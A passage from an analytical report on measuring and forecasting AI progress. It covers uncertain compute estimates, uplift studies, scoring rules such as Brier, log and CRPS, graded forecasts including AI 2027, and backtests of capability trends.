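For other benchmarks, whether a harder test appears to widen the differences between systems can depend on the scale used for scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 1.312 in raw percentages, which suggests that the new test widens the differences. It was 0.976 on the logit scale (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer), suggesting almost no widening.

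Lewis's *General capability* (2026) objects more broadly that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same improvement in capability, whereas a rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. Claims that AI is improving exponentially therefore depend on the measure. One such measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a language model predicts text before the later stages of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, while measures of capability showed no comparable acceleration. If Lewis is right, researchers can still forecast METR's horizon and check the result, but a faster-growing horizon would not prove that capability in general is growing faster.

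Costa's last finding, on independence, is that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit came from METR's time horizon programme. One way to calculate the effective number of sources is to square each source's share of the results, add the squares and divide 1 by the sum. By this measure, the 16 sources named in Costa's record are equivalent to only 1.85 equally large ones. METR's results share tasks and methods, so they can also share errors that more METR data would not reveal.

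Costa chose the systems for a study of compute and capability, and warns that the percentages describe this sample rather than all AI research. A sample chosen for another purpose might rely less on METR. The shortage of systems with both measurements matters more for forecasters, because many structural models need the relationship between the two.

One of Costa's remedies is a fixed panel of open-weight systems that researchers would retest whenever a benchmark changed. Companies can't withdraw these systems, so the panel would avoid the gaps METR faced in January. Costa also wants more than one laboratory to repeat the measurements.

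### Training compute is often an estimate

Outsiders usually estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the training run and the share of full speed that the chips sustained. Leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so in 95 days at full speed these chips would have performed about $6.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The true figure was about $2 \times 10^{25}$ if they averaged 30% of full speed, and about $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ if they averaged 50%. For most systems, outsiders also have to guess the number of chips.

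In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) noted that this count includes training after pretraining, and quoted Anthropic's remark that many models used "considerably less".

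An earlier correction of this kind came after the writer Ethan Mollick published a piece on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic contacted him to say that the model would not count as a $10^{26}$ model (Willison, 2025).

In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov cut an earlier estimate of $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations for the Claude Opus 4 models to about a quarter. Assuming fewer chips roughly halved the estimate. Nesov also now thought 16-bit arithmetic more likely than the 8-bit arithmetic assumed earlier, which roughly halved the estimate again because these chips perform about half as many 16-bit operations per second. Modellers who compare training runs therefore need to know whether each estimate counts 8-bit or 16-bit operations.

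The effect of errors on a fitted trend depends on which estimates are wrong. If all of them are four times too high, the growth rate is still right. Suppose instead that a developer's estimated compute rises from $2 \times 10^{25}$ to $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations in three years, and only the last figure is four times too high. The estimates imply that compute grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year, but the true factor is about 1.6.

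The error also changes the estimated contribution of algorithms. Suppose the developer's systems improved as much as a 3,000-fold increase in effective compute would predict. If compute grew 15-fold, algorithms must have contributed a factor of 200, or 5.8 per year, but if compute grew only 3.75-fold, they must have contributed a factor of 800, or 9.3 per year. Both accounts fit the past equally well, but they imply different rates of progress if chip supply stopped growing. Kaplan attributes most of the recent capability gains to better algorithms.

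Random errors in compute estimates flatten the fitted relationship between compute and capability. If the base-10 logarithm of true compute has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction, the fitted slope will be about 27% too shallow. This could affect results from the seven systems in Costa's audit, because their compute figures are also estimates.

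Anthropic gave only an upper limit, $10^{26}$, for most of its 2026 models. Nesov notes that the largest could still be above it. For a model known to be below the limit, a modeller can enter "less than $10^{26}$" in the fit, which is better than keeping an old guess or leaving the model out.

### Measuring uplift with experiments and surveys

Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, is even harder to measure. METR ran experiments in which it randomly decided whether open-source software developers could use AI on each task. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In an update on a later study, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new recruits.

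The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time, which means they worked about 1.2 times as fast ($1/0.82$), with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.61. The recruits took an estimated 4% less time, which means they worked about 1.04 times as fast, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.18. Both intervals include 1, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

METR thinks these figures are too low because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part or to submit tasks they might have to do without it. METR (2026) also points out in its February progress report that time per task is harder to measure when developers run several AI agents at once, as many now do. Someone who completes three tasks side by side in three hours has spent three hours on each by the clock, but has averaged one task an hour.

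Anthropic surveyed its staff in April 2026. Lifland and colleagues report that the geometric mean of the answers was 4 times, and suspect that the staff overestimated. METR has also found that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

METR studied open-source developers using the AI of late 2025, while Anthropic asked its own staff, who had newer systems and worked at a company that builds them. Anthropic's group was more relevant because the Automated Coder milestone concerns a leading AI company, but METR's method was much stronger. An experiment like METR's inside an AI company would be more informative than either.

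Neither result measures how much AI speeds up overall AI progress, which also depends on inputs such as compute and research ideas. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a speed-up of 1.6 times for engineering but only about 1.15 times for overall progress.

### A forecast from three numbers

Lifland and colleagues use uplift in a forecast that anyone can check by hand. They assume that uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help, grows exponentially. If uplift is now $u$, the Automated Coder needs an uplift of $U$, and uplift minus one doubles every $d$ months, the wait in months is

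$$d \times \log_2\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The 2 is Kokotajlo's judgement, partly informed by METR's experiment and Anthropic's survey. He treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. Using the measured values directly, and keeping the other two numbers the same, gives very different dates:

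| Uplift in August 2026 | Origin | Doublings needed | Wait (months) | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR, new recruits | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | METR, returning developers | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |

The forecast is most sensitive to uplift when uplift is close to 1. Raising it from 1.04 to 1.08 brings the date forward by five months, as much as raising it from 2 to 3. At the bottom of METR's confidence intervals, where uplift is below 1, the formula gives no date. METR's figures are for AI from late 2025, and if the 44 months start in December 2025 instead, the forecast date for the Automated Coder is August 2029.

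The required uplift matters less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full AI Futures Model, would add only three and a half months.

The estimated doubling time relies heavily on Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's earlier trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly to defer to other researchers. Using 3.5 months instead moves the forecast from May 2028 to November 2027.

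Lifland and colleagues argue that exaggeration by staff would not distort the doubling time much unless it had grown considerably. That is true if staff always report twice the real gain, because the real gains of 0.125 and 1.5 are still 12-fold apart. But even a constant bias can change the trend if staff exaggerate their total speed instead. If they always overstate it by 20%, the true uplift rose from 1.04 to 3.33, so uplift minus one grew 56-fold and doubled every 1.2 months.

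The AI Futures Project also forecasts the Automated Coder from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods give similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues take as a somewhat encouraging sign. The methods use different measurements, so an error in METR's human times would not affect the revenue forecast. But the same three people chose the uncertain inputs for all of them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than similar forecasts from teams working independently would be.

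## Scoring forecasts against what happened

Once the data are sound, an evaluator can compare a model's forecasts with what happened. This takes five steps:

1. Record the forecast and its date before anyone knows the outcome.
2. Define the outcome: which test and version, who runs it, and on what date.
3. Score the whole probability distribution, not just its midpoint.
4. Compare the score with that of a simple baseline.
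5. Count how many independent outcomes the score depends on.

### Dates and definitions

The AI 2025 forecasting survey shows why the first two steps matter. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. During those weeks OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement can be separated from later ones only because they were dated. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low in the earlier group and about 10% too high in the later one.

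The 24% came from OpenAI's own test of o3. Epoch AI, whose tests settled the question a year later, got at most 18.7% for the same system. Because the starting and final scores came from different testers, a forecaster could have correctly predicted how much AI would improve and still gotten the final score wrong. Another question, about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

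### Three scoring rules

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best average score when they state what they really believe. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$. The score they should expect is

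$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Only the first term depends on $p$, and it is smallest when $p = q$, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. If the rule used the distance between $p$ and $o$ instead of its square, a forecaster who believed the probability was 70% would do best by stating 100%.

The logarithmic score is

$$-\ln p_{\text{outcome}}$$

where $p_{\text{outcome}}$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It punishes extreme mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score. Giving 1% to something that then happens costs 4.6, and giving it 0% costs infinity.

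For a quantity such as a benchmark score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole distribution:

$$\int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\big)^2\,dx$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the result will be $x$ or lower, $y$ is the actual result, and $\mathbf{1}[x \ge y]$ is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. The score adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. It is in the same units as the outcome, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error, so an evaluator can use it to compare a trend line that gives one number with a model that gives a distribution.

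Suppose two forecasters both expect a benchmark score of 80% and describe their uncertainty with a normal distribution. The confident one uses a standard deviation of 3 points, which gives a 95.2% probability of a score of at least 75%. The cautious one uses 8 points, which gives 73.4%. The table shows how that yes-or-no forecast scores under the first two rules and how the full distribution scores under the third.

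| Actual result | Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score | CRPS (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | Confident | 0.002 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| 82% | Cautious | 0.07 | 0.31 | 2.1 |
| 70% | Confident | 0.91 | 3.04 | 8.3 |
| 70% | Cautious | 0.54 | 1.32 | 6.3 |

The confident forecaster scores better if the result is 82% and worse if it is 70%. Suppose both forecasters make many such forecasts, and the result is 70% one time in five and 82% otherwise. The confident forecaster has the better average CRPS, 2.6 against 2.9, but the worse Brier score, 0.18 against 0.16, and the worse logarithmic score. An evaluator who chose the scoring rule after seeing the results could therefore choose the winner, so the written plan should specify the rule along with the definition of the outcome. None of the three rules accounts for the consequences of a mistake for the person relying on the forecast.

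### Baselines and the number of outcomes

A score means little by itself because some questions are easy. The usual remedy is a skill score:

$$1 - \frac{\text{forecast's score}}{\text{baseline's score}}$$

A skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse. Two common baselines are that nothing will change and that the recent trend will continue. For AI benchmarks, the trend baseline is much harder to beat, since almost everyone expects scores to rise.

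Small differences in score are often due to luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting systems in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, but the gap varied so much between questions that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time.

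Suppose two forecasters' Brier scores differ by 0.02 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 from one question to the next. An evaluator would need about 196 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Models of AI progress rarely make that many forecasts, and the outcomes are seldom independent. If the errors on $n$ questions all have a correlation of $r$ with one another, they carry about as much information as

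$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Five benchmark forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about one and a half.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

AI Digest recruited its forecasters mostly through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 compare with the results as follows:

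| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
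| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call computers and technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The forecasts beat the no-change baseline on every question except the one on public concern. On Cybench, the forecast error was 20 points, against 47 for the baseline, which gives a skill score of 0.57. On SWE-bench Verified, the skill score was only 0.23 because the starting value was close to the result. On public concern, the baseline was about eight times closer to the result than the median forecast.

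About a third of forecasters also gave optional 80% intervals. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of the intervals would have contained the result over many questions. The average over these seven questions was 77%. This is only limited evidence of good judgment, because all 149 intervals for RE-Bench were checked against a single result. Epoch AI also notes that scores on the five benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same general improvement in AI.

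The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting value based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, so the starting value was too low by a factor of almost 1.4. The remaining factor of 1.4 was forecasting error, since the median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

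Three of the questions asked for probabilities and had a clear answer. The median forecasts were 60% for an increase in OpenAI's risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% each time would have given. These results provide no evidence that the group had skill, but three outcomes are too few to show that it lacked skill.

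### Superforecasters and experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes are now known. On AI, both groups expected too little:

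| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' average logarithmic score on these four questions is 1.55 and the superforecasters' is 2.60, where lower is better. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would give the full set of results 65 times the probability that the superforecasters' forecasts give it. But all four outcomes depended on whether language models would keep improving quickly. If the correlation between them is 0.6, the four outcomes provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones, and the ratio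 falls to roughly 4, which still favours the experts.

The experts' lead may not have come entirely from knowing more about AI. Experts who tend to expect rapid progress in their own field will score well whenever that field moves fast. Climate experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but were less accurate. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50.

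Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did not beat the no-change or trend baselines, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the tournament produced only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline and none that it beat the trend baseline.

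The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In late 2025 the institute asked the panel how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed.

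This apparent five-year error was measured on a set of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Each problem is worth almost 7 points, so the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems. The experts were clearly too pessimistic, but a gap of three problems on such a small test is weak evidence of how fast AI as a whole improved.

### Forecasters compared over 18 months

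Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with events since early 2025. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the panel, included his own forecasts:

- **FrontierMath:** Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, which was higher than most of the panel. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
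- **Time horizon at 80% success:** Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, and AI got there in April. Todd had predicted six.
- **Revenue:** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It had reached $100 billion by July.
- **Unsolved maths:** In a survey from December 2024, the median of over 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

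Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His own early forecasts were too low, partly because it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

Todd chose which forecasts to include in the comparison after seeing the results, and many have not reached their deadlines. A record score can only rise, so by October 2026 events could already have shown that a forecast for 2030 was too low, but not that it was too high. Any tally taken before the deadlines will therefore contain too many underestimates. These weaknesses cannot fully account for the large errors on FrontierMath and in mathematics, but they make the overall count of forecasters who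 underestimated progress less reliable. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

How accurate company leaders' forecasts look depends heavily on how the grader treats events that happen later than predicted. Todd suggests that whatever they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online tracker of prominent predictions, had marked only one of five settled forecasts as correct by September 2026. Three of the four misses were 2025 deadlines from the heads of AI companies, such as Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code. The tracker scores an event that comes six months late the same as one that never comes. A forecast that puts an event a few months too early may be very useful to someone preparing safeguards, but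 a simple count of hits would discard it.

### The pace of AI 2027

Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario gives figures for particular months but no probabilities for them, so none of the three scoring rules applies. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) instead graded their own scenario with a "pace of progress" multiplier. The multiplier is 1 if events are exactly on schedule, and 0.67 if progress that takes six months in the scenario takes nine in reality.

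SWE-bench Verified was one of the slowest measures relative to the scenario. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about 0.2 of the predicted gain. The best score was still below 85% at the end of the year. Revenue was higher than predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic's had reached about $65 billion, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario.

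#### How to average the predictions

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at roughly 65%. They averaged the predictions within each category, such as compute or benchmarks, and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Without this grouping, the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* explains in a footnote that the difference arises because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and compute growth was mostly on schedule. For example, if all seven had a pace of 1 and the other eight, two in each of four categories, had a pace of 0.5, the mean of the 15 predictions would be 0.73, but the mean of the five categories would be 0.6.

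Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figure because they are more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of compute than about compute itself. This is a good reason for someone forecasting capabilities, but a company planning its chip supply might give compute most of the weight. Publishing the weights with the scenario would have fixed them before anyone knew which choice would make the forecast look better.

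The choice between 65% and 84% moves the projected end of takeoff by about a year. In the scenario, takeoff runs through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication in April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from about December 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would end in mid-2028. Both calculations assume the pace stays constant, although Lifland and Kokotajlo expect slower growth in compute and staff.

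#### The starting value

The multiplier for uplift was only 17%. The newsletter Second Thoughts took this to mean that AI was speeding up research by 17% of the predicted amount, and argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the figure was low mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting value, uplift in April 2025.

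Suppose the scenario started with an uplift of 1.2 and predicted 1.5, and the latest estimate is 1.25. Measured from 1.2, uplift has grown by 0.05 instead of 0.3, which is 17% of the predicted pace. If the true starting value was 1.0, uplift has grown by 0.25 instead of 0.3, which is 83% of the predicted pace. In that case, the forecast of how fast uplift would grow looks reasonable, but it started too high, so AI will reach any given level of uplift later than predicted. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so both the starting and latest values are estimates by the people who made the forecast.

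#### The revision

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Some of the increase reflects events, such as company valuations going from 44% of the predicted pace in February to about on schedule a few months later.

But the list of predictions had also changed. The AI Futures Project dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also began to estimate uplift separately for public systems and those used inside companies. Replacing old predictions with newer ones is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but it means the rise from 65% to 70–90% doesn't measure how much progress sped up. Grading the August list with February's data would show how much of the rise was due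 to the list. The biggest miss in August was on public concern about AI, which the survey forecasters had also overestimated.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment written around the start of October 2025, judged reality to be about a month behind the scenario. After six months, that corresponds to a pace of roughly 83%, which is higher than the later February figure. In this case at least, the scenario's writers graded it more harshly than an outsider did.

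#### Predictions without probabilities

Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule. Some were easy to get right. For example, the leading company in the scenario trains its AI to follow a written specification, but they admit this was already true when they published, so a no-change baseline would have got it right too. Other predictions failed. The leading American company was supposed to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its lead was more like zero to two months. China merges its AI projects in the scenario, but had not done so by mid-2026.

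A count of hits cannot show how good a forecaster is if the predictions had no probabilities attached. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its 48% hit rate would be impressive if each prediction had seemed to have a one-in-five chance of coming true, but poor if each had seemed almost certain.

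Graders can at least limit their own discretion by listing in advance what evidence would overturn each verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* does this in grading a 2024 essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. Scenario writers could do the same and attach a probability to every number. The AI Futures Project has made some progress towards this by working with AI Digest on another survey for 2026.

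### Forecasts of computing power

Forecasters have predicted computing power better than the algorithms that use it. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the writer Scott Alexander compares Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors and Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model with what happened. Both were close on how much companies would spend on training and how much computation a dollar would buy. Alexander says they more or less predicted the boom in data centres.

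Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year and Alexander now puts at 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%, so this error alone made the forecast of effective compute about 65 times too low, even though the forecasts of money and hardware were good. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of a simple image-recognition task, where most of the easy improvements had already been made, and had said she was less sure of algorithmic progress than of any other input.

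The AI 2027 record is similar. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that compute growth was mostly on schedule, except possibly for the largest training run. Their best guess was that no company had used substantially more compute than OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they were extremely unsure. Outsiders usually have to estimate training compute, so a correction such as Kaplan's for the Claude models can change a forecast's score.

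Epoch AI's best-known compute forecast, from 2024, is that training runs of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations will probably be feasible by 2030. It is too early to score, and it may stay hard to score, because such a run could be feasible even if no company chooses to do one. A forecast from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel will be easier to score. The panel's median expert expects the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024.

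### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

People mostly care about these forecasts because of what they imply for the years ahead, but there is little evidence so far that forecasters who did well over one year will also be right about the next ten. In the persuasion tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, but the difference was well within what chance would produce.

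People with rival views of AI's future often make similar forecasts for the next year. *Second Thoughts* argues that those who expect an explosion in AI capabilities and those who expect slower, messier change differ little in their forecasts for the period before AI is very advanced. Lifland replied that there will be plenty of evidence before then, though interpreting it will take care.

How strongly a result favours one model over another depends on the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. If a fast-takeoff model gives a result a probability of 70% and a slow-takeoff model gives it 60%, observing that result multiplies the odds in favour of the fast-takeoff model by only 1.17. Ten such independent results would multiply the odds by less than five, while a single result given 70% and 7% would multiply them by ten. Evaluators should therefore look for the near-term questions on which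 the models' forecasts differ most, and give them more attention than benchmarks on which every model forecasts higher scores.

Forecasts made years ahead are rare enough that individual cases are worth studying. One is Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as remarkably accurate but lists some misses. The scenario predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. This record is a good reason to take Kokotajlo's later scenarios seriously, but it is a single case, and people noticed it partly because it turned out well.

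A good record can also quickly become a poor guide when conditions change. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given that result a probability below 4%.

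## Testing a model on past data

Comparing a model with past data gives results today, whereas a forecast for 2030 can't be scored until 2030. The drawback is that the people who build and test the model already know what happened.

### In-sample fits, backtests and backcasts

An in-sample fit compares a model with the data its maker used to set its parameters. A close match is weak evidence for the model, since the maker could have tried many curves until one matched.

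A backtest fits the model on data up to a past date and scores it on what followed. The later data can't affect the fitted numbers, but hindsight can still influence the choice of date and equation, and the data themselves. Suppose an evaluator tests how well o3's time horizon would have predicted that of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 222 days later. On the first version of METR's tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes. Kwa and colleagues' paper gives a doubling time of 207 days for the whole period and 143 days for systems released in 2024. o3's horizon is 110 minutes in that paper and 94 minutes in METR's comparison of January 2026.

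| Doubling time | Forecast starting from 110 minutes | Forecast starting from 94 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 231 minutes (20% too low) | 198 minutes (32% too low) |
| 143 days | 323 minutes (12% too high) | 276 minutes (5% too low) |

The evaluator could report an error of anywhere from 5% to 32%. A fair backtest uses the data as they stood at the cutoff and chooses the doubling time by a rule that doesn't depend on the result. Later data would include revisions such as METR's regularization fix of March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less.

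A backcast runs a finished model backwards in time to see whether it reproduces the known past. If the modeller adjusted the model until it did, the backcast is an in-sample fit. It is more informative when the modeller set the parameters from other evidence, without checking what they implied about earlier years. Even then, a close match to the past does not show that the model can predict, though a poor match can expose a mistake in the equations.

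### A backtest of the capability index

Ho and colleagues ran a simple backtest on their capability index. They fitted a straight line to the scores of the best systems up to September 2024 and extended it over the following year. The line came out slightly too low. Every system that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Ho and colleagues think the spread of this technique explains most of the gap.

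The cutoff date was chosen with hindsight, but the choice made the test harder. Reasoning models arrived in September 2024, so a trend fitted to data up to that point was about as badly placed as it could be to predict later progress. The small error is therefore encouraging, although it comes from only one trial. Repeating the test from a new cutoff every three months would show how large the error usually is. A strict version would also re-estimate the index each time using only the scores available at that cutoff, because the method fits all systems and benchmarks together, and later scores can shift the estimates for earlier systems.

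Whether an error is small depends on the scale. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion, a forecast that is 0.1 too low on the index corresponds to an actual time horizon about 45% longer than forecast.

Looking back over all their data, they found that the rate of progress roughly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 index points a year. That was several months before the first reasoning models, so reasoning may not be the whole explanation. In simulations with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling within two to three months, so a forecaster using it might have noticed the change by September. But the method also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none.

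A straight line would have underestimated progress again a year later. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on Anthropic's own version of the index. Two errors in the same direction are a reason to test models that let the rate of progress change, such as the AI 2027 timelines model.

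### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project published this model in April 2025 alongside its scenario. The main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, wanted to know when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that could do the work of its best engineers about 30 times as fast and as cheaply.

The simpler of the model's two methods starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and projects when it will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median estimate of the required horizon was 1.5 months, and Lifland's was 10 years. The method then adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast. The forecasters put about 45% probability on the horizon growing exponentially and another 45% on it growing superexponentially (faster than exponentially).

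#### The superexponential curve

Lifland and Jurkovic described their superexponential curve in words: each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned this into an equation. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, then $n$ doublings take

$$t = T_0\left[1 + (1-\alpha) + \dots + (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right] = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

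Solving for the number of doublings gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-\alpha t/T_0)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The horizon after $n$ doublings is $H_0 \times 2^n$, where $H_0$ is the starting horizon, so

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1-\alpha)}}$$

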